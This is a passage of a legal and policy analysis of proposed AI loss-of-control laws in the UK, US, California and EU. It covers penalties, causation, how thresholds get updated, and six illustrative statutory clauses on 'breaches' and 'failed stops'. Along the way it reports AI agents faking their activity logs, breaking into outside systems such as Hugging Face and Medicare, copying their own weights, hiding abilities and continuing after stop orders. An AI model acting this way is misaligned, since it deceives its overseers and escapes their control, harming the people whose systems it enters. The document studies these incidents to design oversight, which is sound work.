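Courts in Europe have also accepted general standards of fault. In *Intertanko* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice upheld rules that punished ship pollution caused by "serious negligence". In *R v Misra* (2004), the English Court of Appeal rejected two doctors' argument that gross negligence manslaughter was too uncertain. These decisions make it likely that "reckless disregard" in section 8 would survive a similar challenge, even though reasonable conduct is harder to judge in a new field than in medicine. The undefined term "material improvement" is a greater weakness than the standard of fault.

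An American court can refuse to enforce a vague law. A British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so it would try to interpret a vague Act narrowly or, if that failed, declare it incompatible with the Convention and leave Parliament to decide what to do. In either country, legislators could reduce the problem by letting developers ask an agency for a binding ruling before they start a project. Only people who ignored the ruling or lied to get it would then face prison, and a jury would not have to settle a scientific dispute.

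### Penalties for companies

| Text | Status | Fault required | Maximum for a person | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK superintelligence bill, section 7 | Campaign draft | Intent, or falling below a reasonable person's standard | Life in prison | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pending US bills | Recklessness, for the prison terms | 20 years in prison | Dissolution, according to the sponsors' summary |
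| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Pending US bill | None specified in the summary | No prison term reported | No upper limit; at least $1 million a day |
| SB 53 | California law | Usually none | No prison term | $1 million per violation |

Under section 17 of the British draft, a company with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion could be fined £2 billion. For a continuing offence, the court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about £2.7 million a day. A start-up with £3 billion from investors and no sales could be fined no more than £18 million, or 0.6% of its funds, and its daily fine would be zero. A drafter could avoid this by also allowing fines based on a percentage of the company's spending on AI.

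S. 2938 has the opposite defect. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial summary, its daily fine is a minimum, so a university laboratory that was 30 days late with a document would owe at least $30 million. A judge might reduce that fine because the US Constitution forbids excessive ones, but Congress could take the simpler route of setting a maximum and letting the amount depend on the breach.

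Forced dissolution under the Sanders–Casar bill would be a strong deterrent, but dissolving a company does not delete its models, which its creditors would want sold. Tom's Guide reports that assets associated with a violation could also be forfeited. The British draft deals with the models more directly by requiring the court to order the forfeiture and destruction of weights, code and copies. The court must do the same with hardware and "computing infrastructure" used in the offence, with no exception for innocent owners. If the offender had rented its chips, the court would apparently have to order the destruction of a cloud company's data centre.

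### Damages and causation

A regulator can seek a civil penalty for a breach before anyone is hurt. A damages claim comes after the harm and seeks compensation for the people who suffered it. In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

If an agent attacks a hospital, a claimant trying to prove causation must first establish which model the agent ran on and who was responsible for it. The claimant must then prove that a reasonable precaution would probably have prevented the attack, not just made it less likely.

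Suppose monitoring would have cut the chance of an attack from 10% to 6%. It would then have prevented four of every ten attacks that happen without it, so the probability that its absence caused this particular attack is 40%, and the claimant gets nothing. If monitoring would have cut the chance to 4%, the probability is 60%, and the claimant recovers the whole loss. A developer can thus escape liability for omitting any precaution that would have reduced the risk by less than half. Suppose it omitted five precautions that would each have cut the remaining risk by 30%. Together they would have reduced the risk by 83%, so a claimant wins if they can prove all five failures but loses if they can prove only one.

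Courts sometimes relax this rule. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords allowed workers with an asbestos-related cancer to recover from employers who had materially increased their risk, because scientists could not determine whose asbestos was responsible. A legislature could make a similar exception for AI, or have courts award damages in proportion to the probability of causation, so that the claimant in the first example would recover 40% of the loss. Proportionate damages would give developers a better incentive to take modest precautions, but would also make companies pay something in many cases where they had not caused the harm.

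The developer usually holds the evidence, which may be unreliable. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs. A law could require developers to keep logs that their models cannot alter, and presume causation against a company that fails to produce them. This presumption would be less troubling than those in section 8, because the company could lose money but nobody would go to prison.

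The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly does this for products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and does not require proof of negligence. A court can presume that a defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to use another law.

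The law also limits which losses businesses can recover. After a large gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court decided in 2019 that local businesses could not claim in negligence for purely economic losses, such as missed sales. If an escaped agent shut down a payment network for a week without damaging property, thousands of shops could likewise be unable to recover their lost sales. A legislature that wants developers to pay for such harm has to say so explicitly, and should probably cap total liability or require insurance, because a single incident could otherwise produce more claims than any developer could pay.

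## Who should update the technical details once the law is passed?

A court has to apply the numbers in a statute even when they are badly out of date. In September 2025, while considering SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models. A year later OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

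The committee also cited a projection that some models would need about 100 times as much computing to train in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. If that is right, the largest training run of 2026 will use only 1% as much computing as the largest in 2030, and a fixed threshold meant for a few very large companies will cover many ordinary ones. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach a dangerous ability while staying below the threshold, and the two errors are unlikely to cancel out.

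A test written into a law may become outdated even faster. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. If that is right, a test that legislators expected to last four years will last only two. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, the test no longer helps anyone decide which models need more scrutiny.

Somebody therefore has to update the details, and the texts give this job to very different people.

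| Text | Status | Who decides? | How quickly? | Who can block a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending US bill | Secretary of Homeland Security | Within 90 days of enactment, then every year | The courts, or Congress by passing a law |
| S. 2938 | Pending US bill | Congress and the president, on the Secretary of Energy's proposal | No deadline | Either chamber; the president by veto |
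| SB 53 | California law | The legislature and governor, on a state department's recommendation | Yearly recommendations, but no deadline for acting on them | Either chamber; the governor by veto |
| UK superintelligence bill, most regulations | Campaign draft | Home Secretary | Possibly within weeks, but mostly no deadline | Either House of Parliament by annulment; the courts |
| UK superintelligence bill, new precursor skills | Campaign draft | Home Secretary, with the approval of both Houses | As soon as both Houses approve | Either House by voting no; the courts |
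| AI Act, delegated acts | EU law | European Commission | Three to six months after the Commission adopts the act | The European Parliament or the Council; the EU courts |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code | The AI Office, working with companies and experts | No fixed timetable | Nobody formally, but companies can refuse to sign |

### Annual rules from an American agency

Under Lieu's draft of the Kill Switch Act for the U.S. Congress, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of the companies and systems that the Act covers. The Secretary would consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance AI in national security, what the systems can do, and anything else that seemed relevant. But the Act would never cover an organisation that provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, so the Secretary could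 not extend it to a charity that released a very dangerous model to universities.

The 90-day deadline would be hard to meet. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the serious objections, which often takes more than a year. A major rule usually cannot take effect for another 60 days, so the agency would have about a month for the earlier steps. It can skip the consultation if it has good cause, but a court may later disagree and throw out the rule. Because a new rule would be due every year, companies could still be disputing one definition when the next replaced it.

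The draft directs the Secretary to require companies, by rule, to maintain a shutdown capability and report incidents. Delay matters because companies have neither duty until the rule exists. The emergency power does not depend on a rule, so the Secretary could order a company to shut down a system before any rule required the company to have that capability.

American courts limit what agencies can do with such powers. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled its 1984 *Chevron* decision, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court accepted that Congress can expressly authorize an agency to define a term. Judges then mainly check that the agency stayed within its powers and had good reasons.

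Lieu's draft does this for "covered technology", so a new cost threshold would be fairly safe from challenge. It does not do so for "loss-of-control scenario", the part of the bill that most needs expert interpretation. If the Secretary published a rule on what counts as an unintended goal, judges could consider it but would not have to follow it.

A separate limit, the non-delegation doctrine, comes from the Constitution, which gives legislative power to Congress. When Congress lets an agency make rules, it has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a law that lets a federal agency set how much telephone companies pay into a fund for subsidised services. The factors in the Kill Switch Act would probably be enough too, although "anything relevant" barely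 limits the agency.

The Sanders–Casar bill, also pending, is more open to a constitutional challenge. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a new secretary would adjust its computing threshold every year. Because the bill includes prison terms, the secretary's choice of threshold might determine whether someone had committed a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the Attorney General to temporarily list a drug as a controlled substance, which made manufacturing it a crime. The Court left open whether Congress must give more specific guidance when prison is at stake, because the drug law already gave such guidance by requiring the Attorney General to find an imminent hazard to public safety. Congress could protect the AI bill by requiring a similar finding before any change that would make more people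 liable.

An official who dislikes a law could also use the power to make it ineffective. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that an agency's power to "modify" a requirement allowed only moderate changes, and a judge might well interpret "update" the same way. A Secretary who raised the Kill Switch Act's threshold from $100 million to $100 billion would probably lose in court. But a series of smaller increases might survive, so Congress should limit how much the threshold can change in a year.

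### Leaving the decision to the legislature

Under the U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but the definition would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution goes through much the same stages as a bill. Lau and colleagues say Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so they would need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 usually needed, and then President Trump's signature.

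Congress could change the definition without any proposal from the Secretary, so this procedure adds expert advice but doesn't make updates faster. The bill sets no timetable for a vote. S. 2938 has been pending in the Senate since 29 September 2025, a fair indication of how long an update might take.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Unlike either House of Parliament in Britain, one chamber of Congress therefore can't block an agency's rule on its own. American drafters have to choose between rules that take effect unless Congress passes a law against them and rules that need a law to approve them. Only the first kind can take effect when Congress is deadlocked. That makes it the better choice for a number that goes out of date this quickly,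 as long as the statute sets firm limits on the agency.

California considered letting officials update the technical details and decided against it. The vetoed SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to update the law's scope by regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer, but legislators removed that provision to address opponents' concerns. The state's Department of Technology now only makes recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027 and will cover whether three definitions still reflect technology, scientific literature and accepted standards, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

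The Future of Privacy Forum gives this process too much credit for making the definitions adaptable, since the legislature can amend its own laws without recommendations. The annual recommendations will at least give legislators evidence and an occasion to use it. Even if legislators adopt the first set in full through an ordinary California bill in 2027, the changes would not take effect until 1 January 2028.

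The department's task also leaves out the definition of "critical safety incident", though it covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The omitted definition is the one that most obviously needs attention, because state officials concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it.

### British ministers and Parliament

The Home Secretary would settle most of the details through regulations under ControlAI's draft of the UK bill. Parliament scrutinises such regulations in two main ways. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses have to vote for them. Under the negative procedure, they take effect unless either House votes to annul them, normally within 40 days. The House of Commons last annulled regulations in 1979. Parliament usually cannot amend regulations, so a member who objects to one line has to reject the whole set.

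The draft uses the negative procedure unless it provides otherwise. It requires both Houses to approve any new precursor skill, and it was evidently meant to require the same for any new accelerant (a prohibited research aim). But section 6(5) applies this requirement to regulations "under subsection (5)", which is the same subsection, although the power to add accelerants is in subsection (4).

Intentionally pursuing an accelerant carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. Read literally, the draft would let a minister create a new crime punishable by life in prison without a vote in either House, yet require an affirmative vote to remove one company from the register of computing suppliers. A court would probably correct this drafting error, especially because doing so would protect people from punishment, but Parliament should correct it itself.

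A House of Lords committee examines the delegated powers in bills and has repeatedly criticised "skeleton" bills, which leave most of the policy for ministers to fill in later. The committee can only advise, but courts can quash regulations. In a 2016 case brought by the Public Law Project, the Supreme Court held that a minister had no power to introduce a residence test for civil legal aid through secondary legislation. Judges tend to interpret a broad power narrowly when a minister uses it to change something that Parliament has already decided.

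A House of Commons committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. This is sensible because whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is a political question, while how a model scores on a hacking test is a technical one. The hard part is deciding which score corresponds to an unacceptable risk, and ministers and scientists need to do that together.

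### The European veto

The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold by delegated act, after consulting experts from the member states. Under the Act's *Chapter XI*, the change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. They can extend this period by another three months.

The Commission's power also lasts only five years from 1 August 2024, though it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 97*. Either institution can revoke it sooner (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97*). The EU treaties also allow delegated acts to change only "non-essential" parts of a law. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, but it could not use a delegated act to turn a duty to assess risks into a ban on large models.

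Of the procedures for updating a number, the best lets the Commission change it unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. An update doesn't fail just because legislators are busy, and either institution can block a bad one on its own. The procedure is still slow, because the Commission has to prepare the act before the objection period starts. The ordinary legislative process can sometimes be nearly as fast. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July, less than eight months later. But legislators were hurrying to postpone duties that were about to begin. Reopening a whole law to fix one number also gives companies a chance to weaken the rest of it.

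The voluntary Code of Practice is easier to revise, since no parliament has to vote on it. But a company that dislikes a new commitment can decline to sign, so the AI Office has a reason to ask only for what the largest developers will accept.

### If nobody makes the rules

A power to make rules is useless if the person who holds it does nothing. Under ControlAI's draft, something is a precursor only if regulations specify it. The Home Secretary "must" specify computing, the four skills and automated AI research, but the draft sets no deadline. The Act could therefore come into force with every precursor category empty. In that case:

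- a company could deliberately automate AI research without committing the accelerant offence;
- the government could not designate any computing suppliers, who would therefore keep no registers;
- prosecutors could not use the presumption that an improved precursor skill creates a substantial risk;
- the Home Secretary could not give an emergency direction, because that power depends on a precursor skill.

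The ban on developing superintelligence would still apply, but prosecutors would have lost the provisions that were meant to make it enforceable.

The Home Secretary could easily delay writing the regulations. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and the government replied that it was not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). If Parliament passed the bill anyway, a government that disagreed with it would have to write the regulations. A court could rule that the Home Secretary had delayed unreasonably, but it would not write the regulations itself. British governments have left laws unused for decades. The Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter, still needs an order to bring it into force.

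The bill from Sanders and Casar has the opposite default, because it would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had clear rules. Companies would want the government to finish the rules, whereas under the British draft they would benefit from delay. But The Standard reports that the pause would last until the new department was "fully staffed". A Congress that refused to fund the department could therefore make the pause permanent without voting to do so. A president who opposed the pause could end it by quickly approving weak rules.

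Congress found a good compromise in 1984, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for treating hazardous waste by fixed dates. If the agency missed the final deadline for a type of waste, a ban on land disposal of that waste would take effect automatically. The agency largely met its deadlines. An AI law could likewise include simple rules that apply until officials replace them with better ones. The British draft already defines computing, the four skills and automated research, so Parliament could bring those definitions into force immediately and use regulations only to change the list.

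### Standards, expiry dates and reviews

A law can also rely on technical standards, which engineers write and can revise without waiting for a legislature. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices into their safety frameworks. This wording does not need updating when standards change, but it does not require a company to follow any particular standard.

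A law that makes a standard compulsory has to specify which edition applies. A named edition goes out of date, as a number written into the law does. If the law refers to the standard "as amended", a private committee can change people's legal duties, and many of its members may work for the companies concerned. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set binding wages and hours for the rest. An agency should therefore examine each new edition and decide whether to adopt it.

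A standard must also exist before anyone can adopt it. The British government has promised that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Those details would still be proposals, far short of a tested method for shutting down a system that resists.

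An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again. The testing programme in S. 2938 would expire after seven years, but the projection cited in California has training compute growing 10,000-fold over the same period, so the threshold would still need updating before then. The expiry clause also has a drafting error. It ends the programme but not the separate ban on deploying an advanced system without participating in it. Read literally, the bill would then stop anyone from legally deploying such a system, because nobody could participate. A court would surely avoid that result, but Congress could prevent the argument by ending the programme and the ban together.

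An expiry date is risky when a legislature is deadlocked, because the law can lapse even if most members want to keep it. An American law that encouraged companies to share information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November. An expiry date would be safer on an emergency restriction than on a basic duty such as incident reporting.

Mandatory reviews avoid this danger, but a government can review a number every year and never change it. S. 2938 requires the Secretary of Energy to update a plan for permanent oversight at least annually, but it doesn't require Congress to respond. A stronger clause would require the responsible minister or agency to adopt the reviewers' recommendation within 60 days or publish reasons for rejecting it.

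Reviews on fixed dates can also miss the events that matter most. OpenAI's agents went from their first unauthorized message to the Hugging Face break-in in about two months, so the whole episode could have fallen between two six-monthly reviews. The Commons committee wants any material change in a system's capabilities to trigger a new assessment of that system. Legislators could apply the same idea to the law and require a review of it within weeks of a serious incident.

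## How would one warning be turned into clauses, step by step?

Suppose a legislator starts with the sentence "an AI system might act against its developer's instructions and nobody could stop it". It would need redrafting before it could go into a statute, as would the similar statements politicians often make. For example, on 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four guardrails for AI. According to 10 Downing Street, one of them is that AI does what people want and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

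The six clauses below illustrate how a drafter might turn the legislator's sentence into law. They are not a recommended law, and they leave out penalties, appeals and much else that a real bill would need. "The regulator" is the agency that receives reports, and "the minister" is the official who can give emergency orders.

### Facts that someone can observe

In the warning, a system does something forbidden and an attempt to stop it fails. Both events would leave records, so the example defines each event by what its records would contain.

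> Clause 1
>
> (1) A "breach" occurs when an AI system does something that a limit forbids and that no person asked it to do.
>
> (2) A "failed stop" occurs when, after a breach, a responsible person orders the system to stop and it is still acting ten minutes later.

An investigator can check these facts without deciding what goal the system had. The activity log records what the system did, its instructions show whether anybody asked for it, and the stop command is timestamped. Ten minutes is an arbitrary figure. A system as fast as the agents that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 could take hundreds of actions in that time, but a much shorter period would count ordinary delays in shutting down a large service.

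A good alternative is the European code's test of whether people can still reliably control a model. Unlike clause 1, it would cover a stop command that has broken unnoticed before anyone needs it. However, somebody would have to decide how often a command may fail before it is no longer reliable.

### Whose instructions count

> Clause 2
>
> (1) A "limit" is a written rule or technical barrier that the developer uses to restrict what a system may access, change or copy. An operator may add limits but may not remove the developer's.
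>
> (2) Every system has three further limits. It may not enter a computer without the owner's permission, copy its own weights or falsify records of its activity.
>
> (3) A "responsible person" is anyone the developer or operator has authorized to stop the system.

The three limits in subsection (2) apply even if the developer never wrote them down. Without them, a developer could reduce the number of breaches it must report by making fewer rules.

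A drafter could instead refer to the task the system was given. The UK's AI Security Institute takes this broader approach in its research on "cheating". As Mondaq explains, the term covers a model that pursues something outside the scope of its original task, as well as one that breaks a rule communicated to it. A test of scope would cover some disasters that nobody thought to forbid. If a company told an agent to cut costs, the agent might cancel the fire insurance without breaking any written rule. But the developer could reply that cancelling insurance does cut costs, and the court would have to decide how far the task extended.

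### Three grades of severity

> Clause 3
>
> (1) A breach is grade 1. The developer must send the regulator a monthly summary that lists every breach it finds, within ten days of the end of the month.
>
> (2) A breach that has an outside effect is grade 2. The developer must report it within 72 hours after an employee with safety or security duties learns of it.
>
> (3) A failed stop is grade 3. The developer must report it immediately, and the minister may give an order under clause 6.
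>
> (4) An "outside effect" is an injury to anyone, or unauthorized access or damage to computers, data or other property belonging to someone other than the developer or operator.

A quarterly summary would be less work than a monthly one, but it could come too late, as it would have in 2026. An OpenAI team saw some of its agents' unauthorized activity in late May. If the team had recognized a breach, the company would have had to include it in a monthly summary by 10 June, about a month before the agents broke into Modal on 9 July. A quarterly summary covering April to June would have been due on 10 July, the day after the break-in.

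The warning is about a system that people cannot stop, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. Legislators could grade events by deaths and financial losses, as the AI Kill Switch Act partly does, but those measures would miss an unstoppable system that has not yet caused either.

Clause 3 gives companies no protection when they report their own breaches. Section 23 of ControlAI's campaign draft for the UK would have ministers create a scheme so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from reporting accidents. It would also reduce the liability of anyone who materially helps the authorities to identify or prosecute another person's offence, if they come forward before they are under investigation. However, the scheme would protect people who report their own accidents only if they can show that they took the prescribed precautions. A careless company would have no protection, although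 its accidents may be the ones the regulator most needs to hear about. A drafter could add similar protections to clause 3 but leave out that condition.

### Systems that only the developer uses

> Clause 4
>
> (1) This Act applies to every AI system that a covered developer trains or runs, including one that only its own staff use.
>
> (2) A "covered developer" is a company that used AI computing worth more than $100 million, at market prices, in the past 12 months.

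Clause 4 applies from the first day of training, so that it covers unreleased models like the one that caused most of the damage in July 2026. Like the Kill Switch Act, it values computing power at market prices, regardless of who owns the chips.

The best alternative to this clause would apply, regardless of money, to any system that can break into a simulated company network without human help. It would cover a small, cheap model that was unusually good at hacking, whoever had trained it. But thousands of small developers might have to pay for a test that their models would obviously fail.

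### Tests that reach outsiders

> Clause 5
>
> (1) A developer need not report a breach that a test was intended to provoke, as stated in the test's written plan.
>
> (2) Subsection (1) stops applying as soon as the breach has an outside effect.

People outside the company never agreed to take part in its experiment, so once it affects them, they have the same interest in a report as after any other accident. The duty to report should not depend on whose mistake let the system reach them. Anthropic's models compromised three organizations after the misunderstanding over internet access, according to Mondaq. Clause 5 would require reports of all three intrusions, even if hacking had been part of the test plan.

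In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed "both public and non-public files", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. If an agent did this during a test, the outside effect would begin when it opened the first non-public file. Reading the public files would not count, because anybody may read them. If the clause instead said "contact with an outsider's computer", the exclusion would end every time an agent opened a web page.

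Clause 5 excludes breaches but not failed stops. If a system in a planned test was still running ten minutes after its testers tried to stop it, the developer would have to report that immediately, even if the system had harmed nobody.

It might be better to have no exclusion and let developers report provoked breaches as a single monthly total. The regulator could take a sudden rise as a sign that a new model was behaving differently. But the total would also rise whenever a developer tested more thoroughly, so a cautious developer could look worse than one that tested less.

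### Evidence for an order

> Clause 6
>
> (1) The minister may order anyone who develops, operates or hosts a system to stop it, if the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that a failed stop has occurred.
>
> (2) The order must state the grounds, which must be facts about that particular system.
>
> (3) The order expires after 72 hours unless a judge extends it.

Suppose a developer tells the minister that it has shut down a model, but a cloud company's records show the model still sending data half an hour later. Those records would be reasonable grounds. They would also come from somebody other than the developer, which is useful because agents can falsify their developer's logs.

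Under subsection (2), the minister could not make an order based only on general doubts about AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. If that were enough for an order, the minister could stop every advanced system in the country.

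The minister also needs a way to obtain facts about a particular system. Section 27 of ControlAI's draft would let ministers give a company a preservation notice, forbidding it to delete or alter specified data. Section 25 would let inspectors enter the company's premises, copy its records and operate the system themselves. The example would need similar powers, because the minister might otherwise learn of a failed attempt to stop the system only if the developer chose to report it.

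Even with such powers, the minister may not know which system to stop. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack, but that the authorities had not determined who was responsible. Until investigators know which model took part in an attack and whether a person directed it, nobody can state grounds that would satisfy clause 6.

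ControlAI's section 29 would let a minister act earlier, when a dangerous skill is approaching a level that threatens national security. This is a serious alternative because an order made after a failed stop may come too late to help. The example uses the narrower trigger because an order could close services that hospitals and other businesses depend on.

### Six cases and one repair

The table shows how the clauses apply to the six test cases used earlier to compare existing definitions, assuming that a covered developer trained each system and that no test was under way.

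| Case | Result | Reason | Is this satisfactory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot ignores a formatting order | Not covered | The order does not restrict what it may access, change or copy | Yes |
| An agent deletes a database, which staff restore in an hour | Grade 1 if a limit protected the database, or grade 2 if it belonged to a customer | The agent did something forbidden, but nobody failed to stop it | Yes |
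| A model hides an ability | Not covered, unless it also falsifies its records | Doing badly on purpose breaks no limit | Debatable |
| A criminal's model obeys him | Not covered | He asked for what it did | Yes, if another law deals with misuse |
| A model copies its weights and harms nobody | Possibly only grade 1 | It broke a limit, but nobody has tried to stop the copy | No |
| Officials gradually stop overriding a system | Not covered | The system obeys its limits | Only because the warning was about disobedience |

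The clauses deliberately leave out the case of a model that hides an ability. An investigator can see that a model scored badly but not whether the low score was deliberate, so the case fits poorly in a law based on observable facts. A duty to test models carefully might do more good than a duty to report what tests may not reveal.

Clause 1 plainly fails to cover the copied model. If the model rented an outside server and paid the bill, the server's owner arguably authorized the access, so there was no outside effect. Nobody has ordered the copy to stop, perhaps because nobody knows where it is, so there has been no failed stop either. The drafter assumed that somebody would always be able to order a stop. The developer could mention the escape in a monthly list up to 40 days later, and the minister would be unable to act.

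A repaired version of clause 1(2) would read:

> (2) A "failed stop" occurs when—
>
> (a) after a breach, a responsible person orders the system to stop and it is still acting ten minutes later; or
>
> (b) a breach creates a copy of the system that no responsible person can stop.

The escape is now grade 3, so the developer must report it immediately. The minister can order the cloud company to shut down the copy, because clause 6 covers anyone who hosts a system. Paragraph (b) does not cover a model that a company publishes for download or a thief steals, because in both cases a person made the copy or asked for it. Paragraph (b) could cover an unused copy on a disk, which is probably right, since anyone who found the copy could start it.

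### How drafters check a text

The repair adds a paragraph and leaves every subsection number unchanged. This matters because a late insertion can make references elsewhere in a bill point to the wrong place. ControlAI's draft contains several incorrect references, even though a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, supported the organization.

| Provision | Problem | Probable correction |
|---|---|---|
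| Section 20(1), the fine for not taking precautions | Cites section 13(7), which is about reviewing the minister's assessment | Section 13(9), which contains the offence |
| Section 34(3)(a), the review of emergency plans | Cites section 36 for the meaning of "reporting period" | Section 35(8), which defines it |
| Sections 18 and 25(2)(b), on penalties and inspections | Cite section 14(1), but section 14 has no subsections | Section 14 |
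| Section 25(2)(a), on inspections | Treats section 12(9), a power of the minister, as a duty on companies | Section 12(10), the duty to report suspected offences |

The error in section 20 seems to come from the late insertion of subsections (6) and (7) of section 13, which require the minister to publish and review an assessment of the precautions. Without them, the offence in subsection (9) would be subsection (7), the one section 20 cites. In section 6, two subsections refer to themselves because the duty to specify automated AI research appears as paragraph (c) of the definition above it, although it is not part of a definition. If that duty were a separate subsection (2), every later subsection would be numbered one higher and all the internal references would be correct.

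Section 12(10) requires a computing supplier to report suspected offences even if the government has not designated it. Because the slip in section 25(2)(a) leaves out that duty, an undesignated supplier could argue that inspectors need reasonable grounds to suspect a serious offence before they can visit.

Software can do much of the reference checking, which is mechanical. A drafter also has to follow each duty through to its consequences and confirm that every deadline has a starting date. Section 34(4) would fail that check. It requires an exercise of the emergency plans in every six-month period, starting when the first plans "are published", but nothing in the section requires anyone to publish them. Parliament gets only a summary, and the full plans go to a committee and selected recipients. A government that wanted to avoid the exercises could therefore claim that the first six-month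 period had not begun.

The EU institutions' joint guide for drafters and the U.S. House of Representatives' drafting manual both tell drafters to use the same word for the same thing throughout. Drafters should also avoid using one word for two things, but the example does this with "order". In clause 1, a "responsible person orders" a machine to stop, while in clause 6 a minister gives an "order" to a company. Changing clause 1 to "sends the system a stop command" would remove the ambiguity. Neither the example nor the draft of the Kill Switch Act defines "operator".

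It is unclear whether the version of ControlAI's bill that Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament corrects these references. ControlAI had published a text of the bill by 7 September 2026, the day before Sobel was due to present it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Pinsent Masons and Mondaq both quote a definition of superintelligence that uses "capability", while ControlAI's earlier draft uses "capabilities". Somebody therefore seems to have revised the text before or soon after its introduction, but this one change does not show that anyone checked the numbers in the references.

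### What each side would change

A supporter of prohibition would object that the example means waiting for a disaster to begin. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that the threat of losing control grows the longer governments delay international talks. In a post quoted by Mondaq, Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with people's interests, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This is one person's judgement, but anybody who shares it will find a monthly summary far from adequate.

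That supporter could change "has occurred" to "could occur" in clause 6, which would let the minister stop a system before anyone had lost control of it. But a failed stop could occur with almost any capable agent, so the minister could close most of the industry. Some supporters would welcome this, but they would do better to say so in a separate prohibition. They could borrow from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, which describes a ban on systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". They would also remove the spending threshold from that prohibition, since a small company could violate the ban too.

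Opponents of new regulation want different things. The Associated Press reported that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and wrote that the only one AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. That is an argument for leaving decisions to one official's judgement, which clause 6 would restrict. An opponent who distrusts officials would restrict it further, by allowing only a judge to order a shutdown and requiring the government to prove that a failed stop had probably occurred and that lives were in danger.

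This second kind of opponent would also delete the monthly summary, arguing that nobody would have time to read it. The objection is partly fair in the United States, where the government's AI standards centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Finally, the opponent might require the government to compensate a company for a mistaken order. This would discourage careless orders but could also discourage necessary ones, because a company that earns $7.3 billion a year from a system would lose about $60 million in 72 hours, six times the centre's annual budget.
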